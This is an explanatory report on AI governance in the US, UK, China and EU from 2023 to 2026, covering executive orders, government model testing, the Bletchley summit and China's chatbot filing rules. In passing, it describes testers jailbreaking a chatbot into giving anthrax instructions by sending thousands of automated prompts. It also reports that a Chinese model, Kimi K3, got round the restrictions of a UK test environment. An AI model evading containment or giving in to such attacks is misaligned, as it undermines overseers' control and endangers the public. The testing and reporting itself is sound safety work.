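Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, after backing away from an expected order in May, as Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reports. According to TechYes, he had worried that the earlier version could hinder competition with China. Under that version, companies could have shared their models between 14 and 90 days before release.

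*Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), as signed, gave officials 60 days to develop secret tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, decides which models qualify. A developer may ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access to it, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners", such as critical infrastructure operators, to receive it early.

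| | Order 14110 (2023) | Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Duty on companies | Compulsory reports | None; they may take part |
| Models covered | Set by computing power, in public | Set by the NSA, from classified tests |
| What the government receives | Training plans, security measures and the company's own test results | Access to the model |
| Main dangers | Weapons, hacking, loss of human control | Hacking |
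| Lead agencies | Commerce | Treasury, the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency |
| Power to stop a release | None | None |

Trump's arrangement could be better than the 2023 order in two respects. Officials can test a model themselves, and they judge it by what it can do instead of how much computing power it took to train. A small but capable model could therefore qualify, whereas the order's interim thresholds would have excluded it unless it was a biology model.

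The order allows access for "up to 30 days" before the developer releases the model to other trusted partners, so a company could offer less. The Congressional Research Service warns that the review may be too short to find a problem, that major developers may decline to take part, and that officials may define the covered models too narrowly. Because the tests are classified, outsiders cannot check where the NSA has set the threshold, whereas the figure of 10²⁶ was public and open to debate.

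A clause in the order states that nothing in this part authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new models. The clause does not limit agencies' powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

### The senators' complaint

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees in the United States, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. This account comes from a letter that five Democratic senators sent to the administration in August, published in Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down worldwide within hours. The department cited an undisclosed national security concern, which officials later described as a narrow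 jailbreak.

Anthropic and Commerce negotiated in private for 18 days. On 26 June a limited group of trusted partners regained access to Mythos 5, and on 30 June Commerce lifted the restrictions altogether. OpenAI limited public access to its new GPT-5.6 model on 26 June, after talks with the administration.

Commerce had used export controls, under which showing a technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as an export, so its order covered Anthropic's own staff. Biden had demanded information about future models. Using an old law, Trump's Commerce Department went much further and in effect withdrew two existing models from the market in an afternoon.

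Mark Warner, who had written to AI companies in 2023 about their security, signed the letter with Kirsten Gillibrand, Chris Coons, Mark Kelly and Adam Schiff. The senators objected to restrictions imposed without notice and based on standards nobody outside the administration could see, but not to intervention itself. They cited the OpenAI model's break-in that July and wrote that the government "cannot be passive".

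They asked nine questions and wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days. Some concerned which standards and laws the administration would use to restrict a model, who would decide, whether independent experts could take part in the testing, and how a company could present evidence or appeal. They also asked what legal basis officials had for informally requesting changes to a model while an export control remained a possible penalty. With that question they challenged how voluntary the new review was. A developer that has seen a competitor lose its whole market overnight has a strong reason to accept an invitation from the same government.

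The senators feared that customers would turn to Chinese models if they could lose access to American ones without warning. They noted that one Chinese laboratory's share price had roughly doubled after the order to Anthropic. That rise reflected investors' expectations rather than customers' behavior, but a hospital or bank that had built its systems on Fable 5 would have had good reason to look for a second supplier.

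Another limitation of export controls is that they generally do not apply to software that anyone may obtain and pass on freely, as the Institute for Law & AI explains. Commerce could use them to cut off a model that Anthropic ran on its own machines, but probably not to stop a developer from publishing a model's weights for everyone. The senators wanted Congress and the administration to replace such improvised restrictions with a public framework set out in law.

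## Britain's task force and the Bletchley summit

In March 2023 the British government decided not to write a law for AI and asked existing regulators to apply five shared principles. By November it had also set up an institute to test AI models for dangerous abilities, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had promised the government early access to their models. That month 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park. The institute has since found faults in every leading model it has tested, but it depends on companies' consent and cannot stop a release. Britain still had no AI statute in December 2026.

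### A white paper without a law

On 29 March 2023, the day before Italy's emergency order, the UK government published a policy white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. It lists five principles: safety and security, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest decisions and obtain redress. Each regulator would interpret these for its own field. The government preferred this to rules for the technology itself because using a model to get medical advice carries very different risks from using the same model to summarise a long article.

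The principles had no legal force. The government expected to make regulators "have due regard" to them once Parliament had time, but would drop that plan if the regulators managed well without it. It also ruled out a new AI regulator. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, wrote in the foreword that legislating too early risked "placing undue burdens on businesses".

The government knew that language models fitted this plan badly. They were unlikely to fall within any single regulator's remit, and a defect in one model could quickly affect every product that used it. A financial regulator can discipline a bank whose chatbot misleads customers, but the bank cannot retrain the model, and the regulator may have no authority over the company that can.

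The government nevertheless thought it "premature" to regulate such models specifically, and feared that placing too much responsibility on their developers would hamper innovation. It did suggest one measure for developers, a legal duty to report models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. Biden imposed a similar duty seven months later through his executive order, but Britain has not done so.

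### How the task force turned to safety

The task force was set up mainly to help Britain build and use AI, though safety was also an aim. According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, published on 24 April 2023, the money would go into computing infrastructure and public services, and the first pilot projects would start within six months. Ministers modelled the task force on the one that had bought Britain's COVID-19 vaccines, and had it report directly to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and to Donelan.

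In May Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind in Downing Street. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), he surprised them by turning the conversation to AI's risks, and each agreed to let British officials test new models before release. On 12 June Sunak described the promise more loosely in his *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023), saying the three companies would give "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes".

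Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair of the task force. He had invested early in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). In June the technology department had about 1,500 civil servants, only one of whom was a frontier AI researcher. Eleven weeks later the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), as it now called itself, reported that its researchers had over 50 years of experience between them. It had also partnered with organisations such as ARC Evals, a non-profit that had tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release. The task force said its job was now to evaluate risks, since companies would otherwise be "marking their own homework".

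Sunak used the same phrase in a speech shortly before the summit. According to ITPro's *Rishi Sunak’s stance on AI goes against the demands of businesses*, he argued that only developers were testing AI's safety, that they had an incentive to build the best models fastest, and that only governments could properly assess risks to national security. State testing also suited his wish to avoid hurried regulation, because it needed money and specialists but no act of Parliament.

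In November the task force became a permanent body, the AI Safety Institute (UK AISI). The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) sets out four subjects for its early tests:

- whether a model could help people carry out cyberattacks, make weapons or spread disinformation
- how it might harm society, for example through bias or invasions of privacy
- how well its safeguards and security hold up against attack
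- whether it could escape human control, for example by deceiving people or copying itself

The institute would also do its own safety research and share information with companies and other governments. It was not a regulator, would not certify any model as safe, and was not responsible for release decisions. The government promised to keep funding it at the 2024–25 level for the rest of the decade, provided it still needed the money.

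### The companies' safety policies

In September 2023 Donelan asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies before the summit. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI published theirs on 27 October, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. The government's collection of the replies also includes one from Inflection.

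The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists nine areas for the companies to cover. Six largely repeat what companies had promised the White House in July, such as red-teaming and protecting model weights. The other three are preventing misuse, checking training data, and "responsible capability scaling".

Under a scaling policy, a company decides in advance which dangerous abilities it will watch for, whom it will notify if it finds them, and at what point it will slow or pause development. The White House commitments had not specified what a company should do about a bad test result. A scaling policy could specify this, although the company would still choose its own limits.

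Along with the replies, the government published 42 recommended practices, which it described as a point of reference with no binding force. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues used them to grade the six original replies. They gave two points if a company's policy met a practice, one if it might, and none if it failed, for a maximum of 84. At least two people checked each score.

| Company | Score | Where it mainly lost points |
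|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | Checks on training data |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | No published scaling policy |
| Microsoft | 75% | Referred to OpenAI's unfinished scaling policy |
| OpenAI | 74% | No published scaling policy |
| Amazon | 58% | Little on reporting risks; no commitment to outside audits |
| Meta | 48% | Security of weights and prevention of misuse |

These scores measure what the companies wrote, which may differ from what they did. Anthropic, for example, seems to have thought the question about data concerned its users' data, so it said little about its training text. Meta scored low partly because it publishes its models' weights. The government noted that this rules out many ways of preventing misuse.

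None of the six companies met the recommendation to prepare for the worst cases of misuse, including by being ready to withdraw a model quickly, or the recommendation to let outsiders inspect their training data. All six met the recommendation to conduct safety research, but Ó hÉigeartaigh's team suspected that the recommendation was too vague.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has long warned of catastrophic risks from AI, judged the companies' policies more harshly. Its *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023) says none was "close to adequate", though some were much better than others. It also criticises the government for not asking for independent risk assessments. Ó hÉigeartaigh's team had compared the companies with the government's list, so its scores did not account for this omission.

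The request had a more lasting effect than the replies. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish policies of this kind, and four more joined later. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Publishing a policy did not guarantee that a company would follow it. In July 2026, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described an assessment of nine companies for the Future of Life Institute, in which they were weakest at preventing AI from threatening human survival.

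### The Bletchley Declaration

Sunak held the summit on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers had worked during the Second World War. The United States and China signed the summit's declaration, as did countries with smaller AI industries, such as Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. New Zealand joined the declaration a year later.

The signatories were most concerned about frontier models. They warned that misuse of these models, or developers' failure to control them, could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology, and noted that nobody fully understands what these models can do. According to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), developers have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing.

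The countries agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop their own policies in response. They set no limits on AI models and created no body to check on progress. They accepted that their approaches might differ according to national circumstances and law, so China, which was imposing binding rules on chatbots, and Britain, which was declining to legislate, could both sign.

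The summit's most concrete product was a scientific report on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI, which the attending countries backed and Britain asked Yoshua Bengio to lead. He was to summarise existing research without recommending policies, which made it easier for governments with opposing views on regulation to support the report.

### The separate statement on testing

A smaller group discussed government testing of models on the second day. It was made up of ten countries, the EU, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. China was not in the group. The UK government announced in a press release that countries and companies had "agreed a ground-breaking plan" to test models before and after release.

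In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the participants "recognised the importance" of working together on tests, and governments "plan" to invest in testing and share their results where they safely can. No company committed to giving any government a particular model, and the document sets no minimum testing period and no procedure for a model that does badly.

The statement also gave governments a role in arranging outside tests of models "developed within their countries". That wording favoured the United States, where most of the companies were based. Governments remained responsible for protecting their citizens from models built elsewhere, but the statement did not specify how a country such as Britain would get access to them.

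### What access means in practice

When Sunak announced the June promise, his officials had not yet agreed on its technical details with the companies. How much testers can learn depends heavily on the kind of access they have.

| Form of access | What testers can do | What the company risks | What Britain obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat interface or API | Ask questions and try to defeat the safeguards | Little, because the model stays on its machines | Access to some models before release |
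| Version without safeguards | Measure dangerous abilities without first getting past refusals | Misuse if someone gains access to this version | No mention in the June promise |
| Weights | Retrain the model, study its inner workings and ask classified questions on secure government machines | Theft of its most valuable property | Asked in 2023, then dropped the request |

Safeguards make it harder to measure what a model can do through a chat interface. If a model refuses to explain how to make a weapon, testers cannot tell whether it could have done so without the safeguards. They can find out by testing a version without them, but they also need the finished product to see how easily a user could get round its refusals.

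TIME reports that the British government asked AI companies for their models' weights and that the companies refused to consider it. The companies feared that other governments would demand the same and that hostile states might steal the models. British officials then decided that they could do most of their planned tests through a chat interface, and privately admitted that asking had been a mistake. They thought it more important to stay on good terms with the companies, because the institute could not test anything without their cooperation.

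Another problem with testing on a company's machines was that employees might watch. A company that knew the questions could train its model to pass the tests without making it safer. As a compromise, the companies agreed not to log the institute's tests or require individual testers to identify themselves, and the institute agreed not to enter classified information.

Testers therefore used substitute questions. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, told TIME that they could ask about a harmless virus, because a model that gives expert advice on it could do the same for a dangerous one. That inference is reasonable, but the test would overstate the danger if a developer had removed text about dangerous viruses from the training data and left in text about harmless ones.

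Testing depends on time as much as access, but neither the June promise nor the Bletchley statement specified how long testers would have before a launch. A short test may reveal a danger, but finding none is poor evidence that none exists, because another week of attempts might have found one. Irving said the science was not strong enough to rule out all risks, and that some of the necessary experiments could be done only inside the companies.

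According to techUK (2024), a British technology trade association, the institute keeps its methods confidential so that companies cannot prepare for the tests, and it publishes only part of the results. This secrecy leaves outsiders unable to judge how thorough the tests were.

### The dispute over access in 2024

In April 2024 Politico, citing four people close to the matter, reported that neither OpenAI nor Meta had let the institute test its next models, although both were about to release them. Anthropic had released models that March without British testing beforehand.

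Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs and a former British deputy prime minister, told Politico that companies could not be "jumping through hoops" in every country. He said Meta's main relationship was with the American institute. Anthropic's Jack Clark called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement" and said the company was working with the British institute on how to do it.

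Whether a company had broken a promise depends on the promise. Meta had not joined the June promise, and the Bletchley statement did not oblige it to hand over a model. OpenAI and Anthropic had promised "early or priority access", which a company could arguably give after a release by letting the institute examine a model before other researchers or in more depth. But if Altman and Amodei had agreed to testing before release when they met Sunak, as TIME reports, that reading would defeat the purpose of the agreement.

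The most important refusal was probably Meta's, because it publishes its weights and cannot recall them if testers find a fault after launch.

UK AISI reported in February 2024 that it had 23 technical researchers and had already started to test advanced models before release. Computing (2024) overstated the case in May when it wrote that the institute had not been testing large language models. TIME later learned from three people that the institute had tested Google's Gemini Ultra before launch, so Google DeepMind, at least, had kept its promise. Two of the three said the institute had found no significant new risks.

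### Joint tests and their effect

Britain and the United States agreed on 1 April 2024 to work together on testing AI models. This partly addressed Clegg's complaint, since the two governments could test a model together. By November 2024 the British institute had tested 16 models, at least three of them before launch: Gemini Ultra, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

In one joint test, the two institutes found that a version of Claude outperformed every other model they had examined on software tasks that might speed up AI research. They also found that users could "routinely" get round its safeguards. Neither finding kept Claude off the market. The software result gave governments some evidence of how fast AI might advance, and Anthropic could try to improve the safeguards.

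When British testers find a problem, they tell the company, which tries to fix it and reports back. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, told The Star that companies "actually strengthen their system with us". This is plausible, since developers benefit from learning about a weakness before criminals do. But TIME found that the institute often did not disclose its results or whether a company had acted on them, so outsiders usually have to rely on the participants' accounts.

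Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, and Oliver Ilott, its director at the time, instead argued that tests give governments evidence for deciding "if, when, and how to intervene". This is the stronger argument for the institute's work because it does not depend on companies fixing every fault. But it assumes that a government can intervene once it has the evidence, and Britain had no law that let it block a frontier model because of a test result.

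### The AI Security Institute

In February 2025 Britain's Labour government, which had taken office the previous July, renamed the body the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said the changes would help "unleash AI and grow the economy", according to Fortune (2025). The 2023 plan had included tests for bias and discrimination, but by 2026 the institute was concentrating on cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and manipulation of human behaviour.

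UK AISI had about 100 employees by May 2026 and £360 million in government backing. It says its annual budget is £66 million, several times that of its American counterpart. It pays most staff no more than £145,000 a year, and some have given up multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies to work there.

The institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. In one session, four of its experts asked a chatbot how to make anthrax. When it refused, they used a program to send it thousands of varied prompts, and the chatbot eventually produced a list of materials and step-by-step instructions. Davies's team also got past the safeguards on OpenAI's latest chatbot in about six hours and obtained hacking advice.

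In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it withheld from the public because it feared people could use it to attack computer networks. The British institute was the only government body outside the United States given access for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after the announcement. It also reported that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network much faster than a skilled human, who would need about 20 hours.

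The testers published their findings on Mythos while Anthropic was still restricting access, so officials and security experts could use them to prepare. But the decision to hold the model back was Anthropic's, and a less cautious company could have released a similar model without asking the institute.

Accounts differ on how much the institute knows about how companies build their models. It claims on its website to have "privileged access to their development approaches", but The Star reports that the institute's researchers receive no information about how the leading models are trained. The institute may see some internal safety work but not the training itself, though the limits of its access are not public.

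### Why Britain still has no AI statute

In May 2024, Sunak defended his decision not to legislate. "Too often regulation can stifle those innovators," he wrote in a post that Computing quoted. He gave the same reason for opposing a pause in AI development and for supporting open-source models.

Labour had seemed ready to change policy when it promised, before the July 2024 election, "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". But it had not brought a bill to Parliament by January 2025, and no such law was in force by December 2026. Kyle's emphasis on growth points to one reason for the delay. TIME suggests another, that ministers did not want to antagonise companies that could expand or withdraw their business in a struggling economy.

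If a law required companies to submit their models and share information with the institute, the institute would have less need to stay on good terms with them. "We want to preserve our relationships with labs," Irving told TIME, acknowledging that this was hard to avoid under a voluntary system.

Britain has little jurisdiction over companies in California, but it could make testing a condition of offering a model to British users. Italy showed in 2023 that a country could impose conditions on access to its market. Companies might then launch their products elsewhere first, as Google did when it left the EU and Canada out of Bard's early release. A testing condition would also do little about open-weight models that developers publish abroad.

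## China's binding rules for public chatbots

China imposed binding rules on public chatbots within five months of Baidu's first launch of Ernie Bot, whereas Britain chose in 2023 to test AI models without passing a law. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, published a draft in April, and the final rules took effect on 15 August. A company must assess the safety of a public chatbot and file it with the regulator before releasing it to the public. By the end of October 2026, 1,245 services had completed this process. The tests mostly check whether a chatbot's answers are acceptable, and focus much less on dangerous abilities such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

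### Rules without a new statute

The CAC issued the rules jointly with six other government bodies, including the ministries of public security and education. China's legislature did not vote on them, but Chinese ministries and regulators can issue binding rules to carry out existing laws. The CAC relied mainly on laws about cybersecurity, data security and personal information.

The CAC could also build on two earlier sets of rules, described in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026), a guide from the law firm Han Kun. Since March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms can influence public opinion have had to assess the algorithms' security and file details of them. They must also let users switch off personalised recommendations. Since January 2023, the second set has covered synthetic media, including software that generates text, voices and images.

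Chinese chatbots were therefore subject to some binding rules before Ernie Bot appeared in March 2023. In its new rules, the CAC reused the existing procedures for assessment, filing and labelling, and set more detailed duties on training data. It consulted the public on a draft from 11 April to 10 May and adopted the final text on 10 July, according to Digital Policy Alert. EU legislators were still negotiating the AI Act at the time.

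### From the April draft to the July rules

The CAC weakened several of its demands between the draft and the final rules. The table compares the *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023), translated by Stanford University's DigiChina project, with the final *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), taken from AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies.

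| Subject | Draft of 11 April 2023 | Interim Measures of July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of answers | Answers must be "true and accurate" | Companies take effective measures to make answers more accurate and reliable |
| Quality of training data | Companies must be able to ensure that data are true, accurate, objective and diverse | Companies take effective measures to improve these qualities |
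| Banned answers | Filter them, and prevent a repeat within three months by retraining or similar means | Stop and remove them, correct the model and report to the authorities; no deadline |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan where no other law sets a penalty | Only under other laws |
| Users | Must give their real identity; companies may not profile them from what they type | Neither clause |
| Security assessment | Every service for the public | Services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people |
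| Research and internal use | Not clearly excluded | Excluded |

No company could have met the draft's accuracy duty, because every chatbot sometimes makes things up. The final text still bans "fake and harmful information", but regulators can otherwise judge a company by its efforts to improve accuracy. Companies also could not have guaranteed that a banned answer would never return after the three-month deadline. Further training makes such an answer rarer, but users can word the same request in countless ways.

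Dropping the fine mattered less because the maximum was about $14,500, a small sum for Baidu, and regulators kept the power to suspend a service if its provider refuses to correct a fault or commits a serious violation.

The content rules remained almost unchanged. Chatbots must uphold the Communist Party's official "Core Socialist Values" and may not produce material that incites subversion, harms the nation's image, undermines national unity, or promotes terrorism, ethnic hatred or obscenity. The provider is responsible for the content as its producer, even if it only offers the model to other businesses through an API.

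Companies must still use training data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal ground for using personal information. They must label generated images and video under the January 2023 rules. During an inspection, they must explain where their training data came from and how their algorithms work.

The Interim Measures exempt companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. In DigiChina's translation, the CAC's earlier draft applied to the "research, development, and use" of generative AI products, although the Chinese sentence could also mean only research that leads to a public service. Under the final rules, a laboratory can train a model of any size without filing it, and a company can give one to its own staff or sell it only abroad. By contrast, President Biden's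 executive order required developers to report very large training runs whether or not they planned a public release.

For services that reach China from abroad, the CAC can have other agencies block any that break the rules.

### How a chatbot gets approval

The Interim Measures speak of "filing", which sounds like a notification. In practice a company needs the regulator to accept its filing before it can open a chatbot to the public. The latest official notice, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), distinguishes between services with their own models and applications that borrow one. The process runs as follows:

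1. The company decides whether its service can influence public opinion or mobilise people. The Interim Measures do not define this, but a chatbot open to everyone is hard to exclude.
2. It assesses its training data, its model and its safeguards, or hires an outside firm to do so.
3. It applies through the local office of the regulator. A service with its own model needs a filing with the national CAC. An application that only calls an already filed model, for example through an API, needs a simpler registration with the local office.
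4. Officials review the documents and can test the service themselves. If they accept it, the CAC adds it to a public list.
5. The company shows users the name and number of the filed model, and updates the filing if the details change.

At first, companies had no public standard for how safe their services had to be. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published one on 29 February 2024, titled *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes it as a clear standard for the security assessment that the Interim Measures require.

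The committee had published a draft the previous October. Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers* reports that the draft barred companies from training on any source in which more than 5% of the content was illegal or otherwise unacceptable. The draft also listed 31 risks in five categories: violations of socialist values, discrimination, commercial offences, violations of other people's rights, and answers too unreliable for sensitive uses such as medicine.

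To test for these risks, a company builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions. It also needs two smaller banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions the model should refuse and one of questions it should answer. The 2024 standard sets these pass marks:

| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| People check the training data | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Software checks the training data | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
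| The model answers questions on the 31 risks | 1,000 questions | 90% of answers acceptable |
| The model faces questions it should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| The model faces questions it should answer | 300 questions | Refuses no more than 5% |

The last test stops companies from passing with a chatbot that declines every political question. Such a chatbot would do well on the questions it should refuse, but the questions it should answer include some about China's political system, history and culture. The company has to train the model to discuss these subjects acceptably.

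A model can pass after giving 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions. That margin may be tolerable for biased or embarrassing remarks, but a single working recipe for a pathogen could do great harm. A random sample of questions also differs from a determined attack. The British testers needed thousands of prompts to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax, and asking only once would have produced a refusal.

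The 2024 standard also required companies that build on another firm's model to choose one the authorities had already accepted. This kept them from building a public service in China on an unfiled foreign model such as GPT-4.

The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard, replaced the 2024 document on 1 November 2025. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance consultancy, it keeps the 5% limit, the 31 risks and the bank of 2,000 questions, and requires a list of at least 10,000 keywords for filtering. The standard is formally a recommendation, but a company that needs the regulator's approval has little reason to ignore it.

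### The first approvals and the growing register

Baidu opened Ernie Bot to everyone in China on 31 August 2023, sixteen days after the rules took effect. For the previous five and a half months, only invited users and business applicants could use it. SenseTime, Baichuan, Zhipu AI and MiniMax also opened chatbots to the public that day.

Baidu spent most of that time waiting to learn what it would have to do, because the final rules did not exist until July. It also used the time to improve the model, so the period should not all be counted as review. The wait was still much longer than Bard's one-month delay in the EU.

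The CAC published its first list of accepted services in April 2024. The total had reached 748 by the end of 2025, including 446 added that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Ten months later the total was 1,245, and local offices had registered another 955 applications. The CAC accepted about 50 services a month over those ten months, up from 37 a month in 2025.

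Foreign companies can also use the filing process. In November 2026, Apple completed a filing that extends Apple Intelligence to its tablets and laptops in China, according to a headline in Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

### Rules added in 2025 and 2026

China has since added rules for particular problems. A mandatory standard that took effect on 1 September 2025 specifies visible labels for AI-generated content and hidden ones in the file's metadata, so that software can recognise the content even if a viewer overlooks the visible label. China also added a clause on AI to its Cybersecurity Law. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI, treats this as a sign of continued political attention.

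The most detailed new rules cover companion chatbots. They took effect on 15 July 2026 and apply to services that offer "sustained emotional interaction", according to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026). Customer service, education and work tools are exempt. A companion service must remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, step in when they show signs of dependency and respond to extreme distress. It must not manipulate users' emotions to push them into unreasonable decisions, according to Guo's *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (2026).

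The CAC again softened several requirements after consulting on a draft, but this time it tightened protections for children. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that the final rules ban virtual partners for minors and require a parent's consent for children under 14. Companies must also conduct security assessments and file their algorithms, as under the 2022 and 2023 rules.

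Large companies changed their products before the deadline. According to *Are we human?* (Chen, 2026), ByteDance and Alibaba moved to disable customised humanlike characters in their Doubao and Qwen chatbots, and Tencent suspended similar features in Yuanbao. The companies may have found this easier than monitoring users for signs of dependency, but people who used the characters harmlessly lost them too.

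Regulators also look for services that break the rules after launch. In the first phase of a 2026 campaign, they took action against more than 14,000 AI products and removed over six million pieces of illegal content, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree. The product count is several times the number of services and applications on the official lists, which suggests that many products had reached users without approval or had changed since receiving it. The count may also include minor cases, such as a missing label.

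### Workable approval or political control

Supporters of licensing can point to China as evidence that a government can approve chatbots before launch without stopping people from using them. TMTPost's *Number of Generative AI Users in China Hits 602 Mln* (2026) cites an official report that puts the number of users at 602 million as of December 2025. The CAC's approval procedure was running within weeks of the rules taking effect, and the number of approvals has kept growing. Dario Amodei had said in the US Senate that officials could not yet measure a model's dangers. China avoided much of this difficulty by testing the content of answers, which is easier to measure.

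The lists include only approved services. They don't count the applicants the CAC rejected or the small firms that gave up, so how much the system held developers back is unknown. China can enforce approval more easily than most democracies could, because it already blocks foreign services that do not comply. A British or American licence would be weaker if people could use an unlicensed chatbot hosted abroad.

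The design of the process gives good evidence to critics who see it mainly as political control. A service must undergo a security assessment if it can influence public opinion, however weak its model, but even a far more powerful model needs no assessment if its developer doesn't offer it to the Chinese public. Bans on harming the nation's image or undermining social stability protect the state more than users, and their vagueness gives officials wide discretion over what a chatbot may tell people.

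The rules cover more than censorship. Nine of the 31 risks concern discrimination, and others concern privacy, trade secrets and health. The companion rules address the same worries about young users that led American regulators to investigate chatbots.

The criticism about dangerous capabilities is harder to answer. The 2024 standard listed risks for companies to watch for, including models that deceive people, copy themselves, or help with malware or biological or chemical weapons, but it set no test or pass mark for any of them. The national standards of 2025 still concentrated on current harms rather than frontier risks, according to AI Safety in China. The filing rules apply to services, which leaves a gap when a developer publishes a model's weights for others to run. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that in August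 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got round the restrictions of a British AI Security Institute test environment. A bank of questions that checks whether a model's answers are acceptable would not reveal that ability.

Chinese officials do take such dangers seriously. A safety framework published under the CAC's guidance in September 2024 warned that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and seek power. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the 2025 version added the principle of "preventing loss of control" and recommended precautions such as a way to restore an earlier version of a model. The framework is not binding, but the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, thinks it could preview technical standards and possibly regulation. A third version followed in September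 2026, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*.

In May 2026 the CAC and other bodies issued guidelines for AI agents, which carry out tasks with less supervision than a chatbot. Developers are to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions.

China's experience shows that officials can run a prior approval system on a large scale and that companies will adapt their products to it. It provides little evidence that approval can keep a dangerous model off the market, because the CAC has mostly not tested whether models are dangerous.

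The CAC could start by adding tests for cyberattacks or biological weapons to the standard that companies already follow, which would not require a new statute. Regulating models that never reach the Chinese public would require changing the Interim Measures or passing a separate law. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported that the government promised in November 2026 to speed up work on a comprehensive AI law, but China did not yet have one.

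## The EU's unfinished law and the international codes that filled in for it

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the European Union had been working on an AI law for 19 months. The draft AI Act regulated systems by their intended use, which did not suit a model that people could use for almost anything. EU legislators rewrote the draft during 2023 and reached a political deal on 8 December. The deal set duties for all general-purpose models and stricter ones for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The duties took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. In the meantime, the Commission, the G7 and Canada relied on voluntary promises from companies.

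### A draft built around intended uses

The Commission began with a white paper in February 2020 and published its first draft of the AI Act in April 2021, according to Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* (2024). The draft sorted AI systems by their intended use. Software for ranking job applicants counted as high-risk, so its provider would have to control the quality of its data, document how it worked and let people supervise it. The provider of a spam filter would have almost no duties.

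GPT-4 can rank job applicants too, but OpenAI did not build it for that. The draft would have placed the duties on any firm that turned GPT-4 into a hiring tool, even though that firm could not retrain the model.

The AI Act needed the agreement of the Council, where national ministers sit, and the elected European Parliament. The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's launch. Under its text, some of the high-risk requirements would also apply to general-purpose systems that other firms might build into high-risk products. A later implementing act would specify how the requirements would apply, after a consultation and an impact assessment (Council of the EU, 2022). BusinessEurope, an employers' federation, objected that broad rules for general-purpose AI contradicted the law's risk-based approach.

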